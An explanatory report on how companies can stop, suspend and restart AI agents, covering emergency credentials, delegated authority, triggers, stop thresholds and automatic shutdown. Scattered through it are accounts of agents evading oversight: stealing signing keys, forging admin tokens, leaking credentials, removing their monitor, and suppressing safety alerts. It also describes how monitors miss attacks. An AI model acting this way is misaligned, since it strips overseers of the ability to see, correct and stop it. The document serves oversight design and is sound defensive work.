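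For the case of a total lockout, the defenders have the better argument, provided the credential is physical and somebody notices when it is used. Microsoft's sample alert is triggered by a single sign-in. A review team then decides whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks what the person did. Microsoft also recommends changing the safe's combination regularly and whenever someone who knows it leaves.

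An alert limits the damage from a stolen account but doesn't prevent the theft. A thief with a Global Administrator account can do a lot of harm in the minutes before anyone reads the alert, and may be able to switch it off, so a copy of each alert should go to a system that the account can't control. Much of the danger comes from how powerful these accounts are, and an engineer who only has to stop an agent doesn't need one.

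### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent that can reach the emergency credential could lift its own suspension, lock the responders out or alter the record of what it did. It may do this without having planned to, by using whatever key it finds to finish its task or by following a hostile instruction hidden in an email. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the company's own monitoring tool.

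Instructions are a poor way to keep an agent from using emergency credentials. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same agent could reach both a database and its recovery data, and notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. The hardware key's second advantage is that it can be locked in a safe, where an agent can't get it as it could a password in a configuration file.

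The agent can do similar damage without seeing the credential. According to Microsoft, anyone who manages Conditional Access policies can block eligible people from activating a role. An agent assigned to tidy up those policies could therefore lock the engineer out by mistake. The company should keep agents away from the emergency account, and also from access policies, emergency group membership, alert rules and the password vault.

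Microsoft bars service principals, the identities that software uses to sign in, from approving PIM requests. This stops an agent that signs in under its own identity, but not one that works inside an administrator's open browser session, because Entra attributes its actions to the administrator. Such an agent could also use the ten-minute window after a fresh identity check.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which agents hold no credentials for changing live systems. An agent can only propose a change. An admission gate examines the proposal and, if it passes, issues a signed certificate for that one change. A separate program, the broker, verifies the certificate, creates a credential and makes the change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS.

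Every certificate records the value of a shared counter, the revocation epoch, at the time of issue. The broker acts only if that value matches the counter's current value (ρ_rev = ρ_active), so a responder can cancel all outstanding certificates, for every agent, by advancing the counter. In the paper's tests, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start refusing all requests, so an agent that makes a change every two seconds might get two or three more through. Advancing the counter doesn't cancel credentials that the broker has already created. If one of these leaks on AWS, only its narrow scope limits the harm until it expires.

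Human override has its own policy and its own keys, which agents never hold. But the broker still checks the human's signature and carries out the change, so the override doesn't work when the broker is down. This isn't a problem for stopping agents, since they can't change anything without the broker either, but it is a problem for an engineer who has to repair the damage. The design also makes live systems reject changes from anyone but the broker and the temporary identities it creates, so a company that wants an emergency account independent of the broker must write an exception for it in advance.

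He and Yu tested their own prototype against nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each. They report that it blocked every unauthorised change, but none of the cases tested the human override.

### A sample role for an AI responder

The night engineer needs far less power than a Global Administrator has. A role for her could look like this:

| Action | Allowed? | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
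| Suspend agents and block new runs | Yes | All copies in one named deployment |
| Revoke tokens | Yes | Agents' tokens only, so she can't lock out colleagues |
| See each agent's status and number of actions | Yes | Counts and times, without the contents of records |
| Read customer data | No | She can see that records are changing without opening them |
| Export model weights | No | Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a stolen copy can't be recalled |
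| Edit or delete logs | No | Reviewers need a record that she can't change |
| Restart agents or restore their tokens | No | Restart approval is a separate decision |
| Change roles, access policies or alerts | No | She could otherwise give herself everything above |

The permission to revoke tokens has to cover whatever the agent uses to obtain new ones, or the agent will replace them within seconds. In Entra, an administrator can limit some roles to a single application or service principal, which suits an agent that signs in under its own identity. The suspend button is usually part of the platform that runs the agents, and the company has to create a matching role there.

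On ordinary nights, everyone on the on-call rota would be eligible for this role. To activate it, they would need a hardware key and would have to choose a reason from a short list, but they would not need approval. The role would expire after two hours, and each activation would alert the security team and the managers. A separate grant of authority determines who may decide to use the role, and when.

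Each engineer on the rota would also have an individual emergency identity for nights when PIM is down. It would have the same narrow role, permanently active, and the engineer would keep its hardware key at home. A thief with the key could stop the agents and cause an outage, but couldn't read customer records or steal the model. Many companies could tolerate that risk, though not one whose agents route emergency calls. The Global Administrator keys would stay in their safes, which take two people to open.

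Before relying on the role, the company should test every row of the table. Jarmak's checks on an agent's capabilities confirm both that permitted actions work and that forbidden ones fail, and a configuration passes only if every check succeeds. Here, the engineer would suspend a harmless agent, then try to open a customer record, copy the weights and delete a log entry. The suspension should work, and the other three attempts should be refused.

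## Who may stop, isolate or restart a system

The narrow emergency role gives the night engineer the access she needs to suspend an agent. Her authority to decide on a suspension comes from a written delegation, in which someone who holds that authority assigns a defined part of it to a named role.

Some harmful AI systems keep running because nobody clearly has the right to stop them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the analysis retained. In some of these cases a stop had been possible. Mostly, the authority to intervene was missing where the harm was economic, social or informational, as with fraud or biased risk scores, and the technical means were missing where the system was an agent or did physical harm. This split is only a rough guide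 because it rests on language models' judgements about what could have happened. A customer-service agent that pays out wrongful refunds falls into both groups, so its owner should check that someone has both the authority and the technical means to stop it.

Giving everyone the authority to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The case is unusual, and Perez also cites a study of camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But engineers who share a dashboard can all see the same fault and each leave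 it to somebody else, so one role should have the duty to act.

### What the delegation contains

Suppose the company also uses several AI agents in customer service to answer questions, change addresses and issue refunds. Its delegation could cover three roles, including the incident commander, who directs the response once it involves more than one team.

| | On-call engineer | Incident commander | Restart approver |
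|---|---|---|---|
| Role and deputies | The engineer on the rota, then the backup engineer | The duty commander, then the head of operations | The head of customer risk, then the head of security; never the person who ordered the stop |
| Permitted actions | Suspend an agent, block new runs, revoke its tokens | Suspend all agents, cut their access to payments, send customers to human staff | Approve a restart, in full or with fewer permissions |
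| Systems covered | Any one agent, with all its running copies | The whole customer-service operation | Whatever the other two have stopped |
| Trigger | Five refunds in ten minutes with no matching customer request | The same fault in two agents, or a suspended agent that keeps acting | A written request from the engineer who led the repair |
| Duration | Two hours, renewable by the commander | Twelve hours, renewable by the head of operations | One restart, within 24 hours of approval |
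| Whom to notify | The commander at once, the product manager within 30 minutes | Senior managers, lawyers and the model's provider within an hour | Everyone who heard about the stop |
| Reserved to others | Stopping the whole service, restart, rollback, deleting data | Restart, notices to affected customers | Carrying out the restart |

The duration row limits how long the engineer can use her powers, but an agent she stops stays off until someone approves a restart. If the suspension ended when her powers did, an agent she stopped at three in the morning could restart at five without anyone's approval.

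Deputies need a rule for when they take over, such as after five minutes without an answer from the original holder of the authority. It does little harm if both people order a stop, but they could give opposite answers about a restart. Only one person should therefore hold restart authority at any moment, and the rota should show who that is.

Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that authority held by a committee tends to stall when speed matters. They want banks to give each high-risk AI system an owner whom regulators can identify by name. Delegating authority to a role meets this requirement if the rota names one person for every hour. In a survey of 230 American banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which employs Duffus and May, about 72% felt least prepared either to shut down a model or to report AI failures to regulators. The figure combines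 two answers and comes from a company that sells compliance products, so it doesn't show how many banks lack a named owner.

The agent also needs its own document. In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, written for the Governance Institute of Australia, Popovski recommends that boards and executives approve a statement of authority for each agent. It would list the decisions the agent may make, its operating thresholds, when it must escalate and which areas need human review. The company should write the two documents together, so that the engineer has a clear trigger to act when the agent exceeds its authority.

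### Why stopping can sit lower than restarting

Stopping an agent is usually urgent and easy to undo, while restarting it renews the risk and can usually wait. Suppose a faulty agent issues a wrongful refund of $50 every ten seconds. Waiting an hour for permission to stop it would cost $18,000, while waiting an hour for permission to restart it would mean an hour of longer queues for human staff. OpenAI's restart in July 2026 shows the risk of hurrying, since agents were back on the internet within a day of the evaluations resuming.

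A company can let any one of several people stop an agent but require two to agree on a restart. Suppose two engineers each recognise a real fault 70% of the time, independently. They would catch 91% of faults (1 − 0.3²) if either could stop the agent, but only 49% (0.7²) if both had to agree. Letting either engineer stop the agent also leads to more needless stops. If each independently raises a false alarm on 5% of nights without a fault, they would stop the agent needlessly on 9.75% of those nights, compared with 0.25% if both had to agree.

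Requiring a second person's agreement helps with restarts, because an unsafe restart then needs two people to approve it. As with approvals for emergency credentials, the gain is small if the approver relies on the engineer who led the repair, who naturally wants to believe that it worked. The approver should come from another team and look at the evidence directly. The recovery phase covers what that evidence should include.

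### When stopping does harm

The argument is weaker for systems that people depend on from minute to minute. Perez gives examples from older technologies. An abrupt halt in a process plant can release dangerous material, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Halting one train affects others across the network. Even stopping an escalator without cause can injure its riders.

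When a hospital uses an agent to sort brain scans so that radiologists read the likely strokes first, the radiologist in charge of the shift should decide whether to suspend it, rather than an engineer or a more senior manager who is at home. If an engineer suspends it, the radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a stroke may wait behind ten people with headaches. Leaving it on is worse if it has begun to put strokes last. An engineer can see that the ranking has changed but, unlike the radiologist in charge, can't judge how much a delay matters that night.

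A fallback makes this decision much easier. Duffus and May argue that if managers won't switch a system off because essential work would stop, the kill switch is of no practical use. They suggest manual processing, simple fallback rules, reduced service or an alternative system, and want the fallback tested. At the hospital, the delegation could let the radiologist switch to order of arrival and call in a colleague to keep the queue short. The authority can then stay low in the hierarchy. Moving the decision upwards when there is no fallback adds delay without making it safer to stop the system or to leave it running.

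Restarts can be urgent in these settings too. Each hour without the sorting agent may harm someone, so the hospital can't leave restart approval until the next working day. A different person must still approve the restart, and that person has to be on call. An agent that helps balance a power grid needs similar on-call cover, and the control room should take over its work before anyone suspends it.

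### The decisions OpenAI said it would clarify

In its August 2026 report, OpenAI promised to clarify who may make five kinds of decision when a model misbehaves:

- pausing or terminating the affected activity;
- isolating systems;
- imposing containment measures;
- coordinating notices to affected parties, where appropriate;
- approving restoration.

OpenAI also said it would specify which teams must take part in a response. Staff who receive its most severe alerts can already end the experiments concerned, so the list mainly covers what happens around and after that first stop. It sensibly makes restoration a separate decision. But the company has not said whether the person who ordered a pause will also be able to order the restoration, or who will decide if the security team wants to isolate a system and the research team objects.

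Notification is the decision engineers are most likely to overlook, because it doesn't change the system. A premature notice may accuse the wrong party or alarm customers needlessly, but a late one leaves people exposed when they could have changed a password. The example delegation therefore doesn't let either the engineer or the commander make this decision, but the company should set a deadline for whoever makes it.

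The plan goes further than the industry's published safety frameworks. Perez examined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a running model. OpenAI's list is still a commitment to assign authority, so responders can't use it until the company names the roles.

### Independence from the product team

A team whose success depends on an agent has reasons to hope an alarm is false. If it stops the agent, it misses its targets and gets complaints the same day, while the harm it prevented never appears in its figures. This is an argument for giving the authority to stop it to people who don't benefit from the deployment.

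The usual reply is that the product team knows the system best and can tell a busy morning from a malfunction because it knows, for example, that refunds triple after a recall. American nuclear regulators accepted a similar argument when they drafted a rule on emergency action at power plants. An internal review group had recommended that plant staff get the agreement of the most senior regulatory official available before departing from their licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to require this in *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982), because it feared that the requirement would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to regulatory officials on site who were not qualified to judge the action.

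Outsiders can also be too remote to act in time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to its leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both can examine whether the rules for stopping are sound, but neither can replace someone who can stop an evaluation outside working hours.

Much of the conflict disappears if the product team can stop the agent but can't veto anyone else's stop. The team's knowledge matters most for working out what went wrong, and less for a suspension whose trigger anyone can observe, although a responder should still ask the team if it can answer quickly. For a restart, the team can explain the fault and propose the repair, and someone outside the team can decide whether to restart. It's unclear how much independence would have helped in the July 2026 incident,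 because OpenAI hasn't said which team included the staff who advised against stopping on 27 June.

### Model providers and their customers

Many companies rent the model behind their agent. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Billy Hurley asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to use the kill switch when the AI is part of a vendor's software. Both need one, because they control different parts of the system. The customer can remove the agent's access to the customer's records and payments. The provider can cut off the model, but it often can't cancel a database key that the customer issued.

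The provider's stop can also be far too broad. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access came back in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. A customer whose agents ran on Fable 5 needed a fallback, however carefully it had decided who could stop them.

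Popovski argues that the organisation deploying an agent must stay accountable for it and can't pass that responsibility to the developer. Duffus and May point out that a bank may answer to regulators for a system that only its vendor can take offline. A named owner inside the bank then has no real authority unless the contract grants it, and older software contracts typically don't. Duffus and May recommend contract terms that require the vendor to report incidents promptly, give the bank a view of the model and its data, pass on complaints that suggest a fault and announce changes to the model.

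A customer with a contractual right to stop an agent also needs the technical means to do it. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload an identity that they can revoke through their cloud platform. The customer can then stop one agent without phoning the provider. This works if the agent runs in the customer's own cloud account. If the agent runs inside the vendor's product, the customer may only be able to cut the connection between that product and the customer's data.

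The contract should also cover restarts. Either the provider or the customer should be able to stop the agent, and it should run again only when each side that stopped it has lifted its stop. Otherwise, a provider that fixes a fault affecting all its customers could restart an agent that one customer had suspended for a different reason.

### Authenticating a stop order

An attacker who impersonates someone authorised to stop systems can cause an outage at any time. The attacker might also switch off an agent that screens payments for fraud just before making a fraudulent one. Authorising more people to stop systems gives attackers more people to impersonate.

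If the company's console requires a responder's hardware key, an order sent through it proves who gave it. Phone calls and chat messages are much weaker evidence, since an attacker can imitate a voice or take over an account. An engineer who receives an order by phone or chat can call the responder back on the number in the rota. If her own delegation covers the action, she can also treat the message as a tip, check whether the trigger has occurred and decide for herself, so the sender's identity hardly matters.

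The person who receives an order can't always check it herself, as when a customer asks a model provider to suspend its agents. The provider needs a list, agreed in advance, of people who may ask, and a way to verify each of them. A written order should carry a digital signature and name the system, the action and the time. It should also include a single-use number, so that an attacker can't save a genuine order and send it again later.

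The signature on a stop or restart order has to depend on something that the agents can't reach, as OpenAI's agents showed. On 26 June, they sent the company's software server a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and a flaw caused the server to return one with a valid signature. On 13 July, they stole the server's signing key and used it to make another administrator token, which the server accepted. If a company sent stop and restart orders through such a server, an agent could approve its own restart. The company should keep the signing keys on separate hardware and verify restart orders through a second channel.

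Orders to stop a system can be checked less strictly than orders to restart it. If a mistaken suspension would do little harm, the operator can carry out the order at once and verify it within a few minutes, because wrongly refusing a stop may do more harm than a brief outage. For the hospital's scan-sorting agent, the operator should verify the order before acting, unless the fallback is good enough to make a false order harmless.

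### Emergency authority in nuclear plants and aircraft

In an emergency, US law allows nuclear operators and pilots to break some of the strict rules they work under. Sections 50.54(x) and (y) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations cover nuclear operators, and section 91.3 of Title 14 covers pilots.

| | Nuclear plant | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An emergency in which immediate action is needed to protect public health and safety, with no adequate action within the licence immediately apparent | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action |
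| Holder | The plant's licensee, with the approval of at least a licensed senior operator | The pilot in command |
| Limit | The action must be reasonable | The pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires |
| Later report | To the regulator as soon as practical, and within one hour | In writing, if the regulator asks for it |

Before the nuclear rule, plants could not depart from their licence conditions under any circumstances, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said this had made staff reluctant to act. It gave the example of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks of emergency cooling water pressurised with nitrogen, to keep the gas out of the reactor core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. The commission intended plants to depart from their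 licence conditions rarely, and only when there was no time to amend the licence.

The commission also promised not to punish staff for a departure unless their action was unreasonable in the circumstances. A company could make the same promise in its own delegation to reassure engineers who fear blame. But the commission's promise was vague. It admitted that its draft gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified and gave inspectors no standard for judging them, and it asked the public for suggestions.

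The rule sets a minimum rank for making the decision. Commissioner Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to decide because ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft for public comment, the decision passes to more senior plant staff if they are available. They need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. This keeps the chain of command clear, but the person deciding can be someone who knows less about the reactor. An industry template had required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, and the commission allowed plants to keep that stricter practice.

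*Facility licensee requirements*, a separate set of nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the power almost word for word and requires approval before the action. The one-hour deadline comes from *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the same code. As the event continues, the plant must also report how well its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. An AI company's responders could adopt that last duty unchanged. At OpenAI, it might have brought the agents' message board to the leaders' attention sooner.

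The pilot's power is broader and simpler. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and gives her final authority over its operation, so she needs nobody's approval. A drone pilot is more like the night engineer, since neither is aboard the machine she controls. The same code's *In-flight emergency* gives drone pilots nearly the same power and the same duty to report on request, so a pilot doesn't have to be in danger herself to have this authority.

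The comparison with AI fails because both rules let people depart from safety requirements, while an engineer who suspends an agent usually departs from none. Even shutting down a reactor can be an ordinary duty, since the technical specifications sometimes require it. The rules are closer to the case of an action that nobody thought to list, such as disconnecting a whole office network because a suspended agent is still acting from somewhere inside it. The delegation could let the incident commander take reasonable unlisted action when no listed action will contain the harm, but still exclude restarting the system and deleting logs.

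A reactor or an aircraft also has a clear boundary and a crew that knows it is in charge, but an agent may depend on a model provider, a cloud company and several customers, each of which can stop only part of it. Older machines don't work against the people trying to stop them. Perez observes that a train resists only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

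Finally, people trust the judgement of pilots and senior reactor operators partly because regulators license them after training and tests. The night engineer may have joined the rota last week. Until her company has trained her, it has more reason to give her a short list of permitted actions than to allow her a pilot's discretion.

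## Triggers, default actions and automatic stops

A short list of permitted actions helps the night engineer only if she can tell when each one applies. Suppose the list allows her to suspend an agent for "serious misalignment", which roughly means pursuing something its developers and users don't want. She would have to judge the agent's aims, and colleagues could dispute her judgement for weeks. If the list allows her to suspend an agent for using a credential the company never issued to it, she only has to compare the credential in the database log with those issued to the agent.

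### Writing a trigger

A trigger is easiest to use under pressure when the engineer can observe it directly, the company has set its severity in advance, and it leads to a single action.

The severity of an incident determines how much disruption is reasonable. OpenAI plans three levels of response to misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. Staff would contain the problem at once, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next one. The company is also writing escalation rules for behaviour such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such behaviour is easier to observe than "misalignment", but responders would still have to interpret it. For instance, agents in a hacking test are supposed to get past some boundaries.

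A company can turn such phrases into events that show up in a log:

| Vague wording | Observable trigger | Severity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment | The agent uses a key that the company never issued to it | Severe | Suspend every copy of the agent |
| Unauthorised coordination | One run reads a file that an unrelated run wrote | Severe | Pause both runs |
| Monitoring problems | The monitor sends no report for five minutes | Severe | Stop the workload |
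| Unusual activity | Refunds in the past hour exceed twice the usual number | Moderate | Page the on-call engineer |

A trigger that lets the engineer "suspend, isolate or escalate as appropriate" gives her a second decision to make when she has the least time. It can also be read leniently. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a coding agent at OpenAI that another agent had told never to disable its monitor. When the coding agent handed the work to a subagent, it loosened the requirement to monitoring "as appropriate", and both took this as permission to remove the monitor. A tired engineer who is reluctant to shut anything down could read a vague trigger the same way.

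Numerical triggers need a time period, and often more than one. An agent that changes 49 records an hour never reaches a limit of 50 an hour, but it changes 1,176 in a day, which a second, daily limit would catch.

Some of the best triggers are traps, and a common one is a fake password that no legitimate task needs, left where an intruder might look. Hardly anyone uses it by accident, so an alarm from it is much more likely to be real than one based on unusual activity. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but does not describe them.

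### The stopping threshold

Even a precise trigger can go off when nothing harmful is happening. For example, an agent may have used a key that isn't on the approved list because a colleague issued it an hour ago and forgot to add it. Whether to stop the agent anyway depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, and on how much harm would come from stopping the agent needlessly or from letting a real incident continue.

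Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that the company avoids by stopping now, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. If the engineer stops the agent, the company loses *C* when the alarm is false, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. If she lets it run, the company suffers *H* when the alarm is real, so the expected loss is *pH*. Stopping is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

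*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

For illustration, if *H* is $2 million and *C* is $50,000, the threshold is 2.4%, so she should stop the agent even if 97 out of 100 such alarms are false. If a needless stop costs $500,000 instead, the threshold rises to 20%.

Harmful sessions are usually rare, which keeps *p* low even when the monitor is good. Suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 10 false ones a day, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Stopping on every alarm is worthwhile at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

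| Cost of a needless stop | Threshold | Chance that an alarm is real | Daily cost of needless stops | Daily harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.4% | 8% | $500,000 | $1.8 million |
| $500,000 | 20% | 8% | $5 million | $1.8 million |

If the company suspends only the session that raised the alarm, a needless stop might cost $5,000, and the threshold falls to about 0.25%. Almost any credible alarm would then justify a stop, provided the harm stays within that session.

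A better monitor also helps, though the available figures leave much unknown. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent trajectories (records of what the agents did). It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or less than one per 10,000 trajectories. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and the monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity. If the example's false-alarm rate were as low as 0.01%, 47% of alarms would be real, and stopping on every alarm would be worthwhile at either cost.

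However, a monitor can also raise few alarms because it misses things. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor overlooks in real use. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring give reason not to assume 90% detection. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 40 simulated attacks each went through ten monitoring trials. Half escaped every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. The detection rate in a single trial must therefore have been between 23% and 47%. At 23%, with the original false-alarm rate, only 2.2% of the example's alarms would be real, slightly too few to justify even the $50,000 stop. Running the same monitor again would help little, since it consistently missed half of the attacks.

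The formula also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- A stop may come too late to prevent all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold at the lower cost doubles to about 4.8%.
- Much of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, and a company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low.
- Nobody knows *p* precisely, least of all for a kind of misbehaviour that has not happened before.
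- The engineer can investigate before she decides, but the agent keeps running while she does.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has set a limit on that last option. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) reported the rule on 18 August, a week before the company published its own account.

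This rule shifts the burden of proof, which normally falls on the person who wants to halt a colleague's work. The person who wants the work to continue must show that nothing is wrong. Once the time is up, doubt is enough to stop the work, so a responder doesn't need to estimate *p* or win an argument with the research team.

OpenAI's rule suits activities that are cheap to interrupt. If a pause costs $50,000, as in the example, staff should let an agent run only if they think the chance that the alarm is real is below 2.4%, which is close to establishing that it is false. If a pause costs $500,000, they could reasonably continue with a 10% chance that the alarm is real, and OpenAI's rule would make them pause too often. Most internal evaluations are probably closer to the $50,000 case, since no customers depend on them.

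Under this wording, staff also cannot call an accurate alert false merely because they think the activity is unimportant. The lack of such a rule mattered on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff advised against stopping after an accurate alert about network scanning. But the rule would have required them to pause only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe, and OpenAI hasn't published a full list of those. Staff are also "expected" to pause, but the rule doesn't specify who may grant an exception.

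### Why 30 minutes may be too long

The clock starts only when someone receives the page. OpenAI separately aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checking frontier training runs and internal coding work at least every 30 minutes. If the check, the notification and the investigation each took 30 minutes, an agent could run for 90 minutes before anyone paused it.

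On 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board by 05:04, 29 minutes later. On 26 June, they created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's software server within 22 minutes of obtaining an administrator token.

OpenAI's monitoring can be faster than its targets. In September, a model in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In OpenAI's own replay of the July incident, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before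 the breach. Responders could therefore have used their full half-hour and still paused the runs in time.

How long responders can afford to investigate depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose it grows by *r* dollars a minute, and an investigation of *T* minutes settles whether the alarm is real. Waiting costs *prT* on average and saves the company (1 − *p*)*C* in needless stops, so it pays only if:

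*T* < (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pr*)

With the 8% alarm and the $50,000 stop, the engineer can investigate for up to about 67 minutes if the agent would do its $2 million of harm evenly over four hours. OpenAI's rule is well within that limit. If the agent would do the same harm in 20 minutes, she has about five and a half minutes, and a 30-minute investigation would end after all the damage was done.

Pausing first and investigating afterwards makes more sense for fast agents. OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who examines what the model did and may let it continue if the monitor was wrong. The agent can't keep acting during the investigation, even if it takes 30 minutes. A company can pause first for any agent whose work can wait, and keep the investigate-first rule for systems that people rely on from minute to minute.

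### When nobody answers

A rule about what responders must do has no effect if they are asleep or their phones are off. The company therefore needs a default action, and what that action is matters as much as when it happens. OpenAI is working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations if the people it pages don't respond "within a short period of time", which it has not defined. On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the agents. A default might have shortened that delay, but only if the cause was that nobody answered. If responders spent the time diagnosing the problem, a timer that stopped when someone answered would have made no difference.

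The timer should start when the alert goes out and stop only when a named person records a decision. Acknowledging the alert should not stop it, because a responder might press "acknowledge" and fall asleep again without deciding anything. A decision to let an agent continue should also expire, perhaps after another 30 minutes, so that nobody can postpone the default action indefinitely without looking at new evidence.

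If a company rarely tests its rota, it may often end up with the default action because nobody answers the alert. If three people each have a 0.3 chance of being reachable, like the sleeping approvers, an alert would go unanswered on about a third of nights. On each of those nights, the agent that alters a record every two seconds would change 300 records before a ten-minute timer cut off its access.

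Stopping the agent is the right default for an internal evaluation, but it could hurt someone if the agent routes emergency calls. If nobody answers an alarm about that agent, its calls should go to human operators. If no operators are available, the company has no safe default and needs people on duty instead. The hospital with the scan-sorting agent can have an unanswered alarm return the scans to order of arrival, provided it has tested that fallback.

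A working monitor can also fail to alert anyone. In another case that OpenAI disclosed in October, a researcher had told a coding agent not to post anything in the company's Slack. The agent decided that this covered safety alerts and ordered its subagent to suppress them, which the subagent did by emptying the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one was notified. Neither this run nor the one that lost its monitor stopped automatically. Help Net Security reports that neither case was rated P0, the only severity that pages OpenAI's security team immediately.

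Both cases deserved a more urgent rating than their immediate harm alone would justify, because an agent can trip every other trigger unnoticed when its alerts aren't working. A simple protection is to have the monitor send a short test message every few minutes through the same route as its alerts. If the message doesn't arrive, a separate system pages someone or stops the workload. OpenAI plans to require a documented case for how it will monitor each category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. Its automatic reviewer now has specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring.

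### Giving a machine the right to stop

Automatic stopping removes the wait for a person's decision, but people still make the important choices beforehand: what the system may monitor, which action it may take and how much certainty that action requires. Since the system is in effect authorised to make a decision, the company should include it in the same delegation of authority as the on-call engineer, specifying its trigger, its limits and a named person accountable for its stops.

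OpenAI has moved towards this in stages. In August it described "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as its end goal. On 2 September it wrote to House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). In November it introduced a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off their model output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

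Either a researcher or a machine can make that decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that to stop a job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the job's identifier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* says that whether a person or a machine decides depends on the details and severity of the problem. Neither gives the triggers, so it is unclear how many severe alerts now lead to a stop without a person and how many still go through the 30-minute rule. An agent that makes a change every two seconds can make about 17 in 35 seconds and 900 in 30 minutes, so the speed of the switch matters far less than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

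If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, the default is that research jobs cannot get any model output. This protects against an agent that disables Control Room to keep running, but an ordinary fault can also interrupt every job that depends on the service. OpenAI can accept that risk more easily in research than in its products, which have separate systems for taking models offline.

The automated system should be allowed to do less than it technically can. It can sensibly suspend one session or job when a severe trigger fires, since a person can correct a mistaken suspension later. It should not approve a restart, delete data or shut down the whole customer service operation because one agent looks suspicious. A wider stop could still be automatic if several independent triggers fire together, and the company would have to decide in advance how many triggers are required.

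People whose agents are stopped automatically also need to know what the stop means. When a company uses OpenAI's API to run an agent, a monitor can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* states that a flag doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed its instructions, and that the monitor can flag legitimate activity. Even so, the API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. The customer must not retry the work automatically, and the person responsible for the work has to check what the agent has already done, because the monitor may detect a problem only after the action is complete.

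This makes the machine's decision final for that conversation, whereas the user can override it in the long-running sessions. Allowing an override is better when the user can judge whether the alarm was false and bears most of the harm if that judgement is wrong. A stop that the user can override is a poor safeguard against a user who wants the agent to misbehave.

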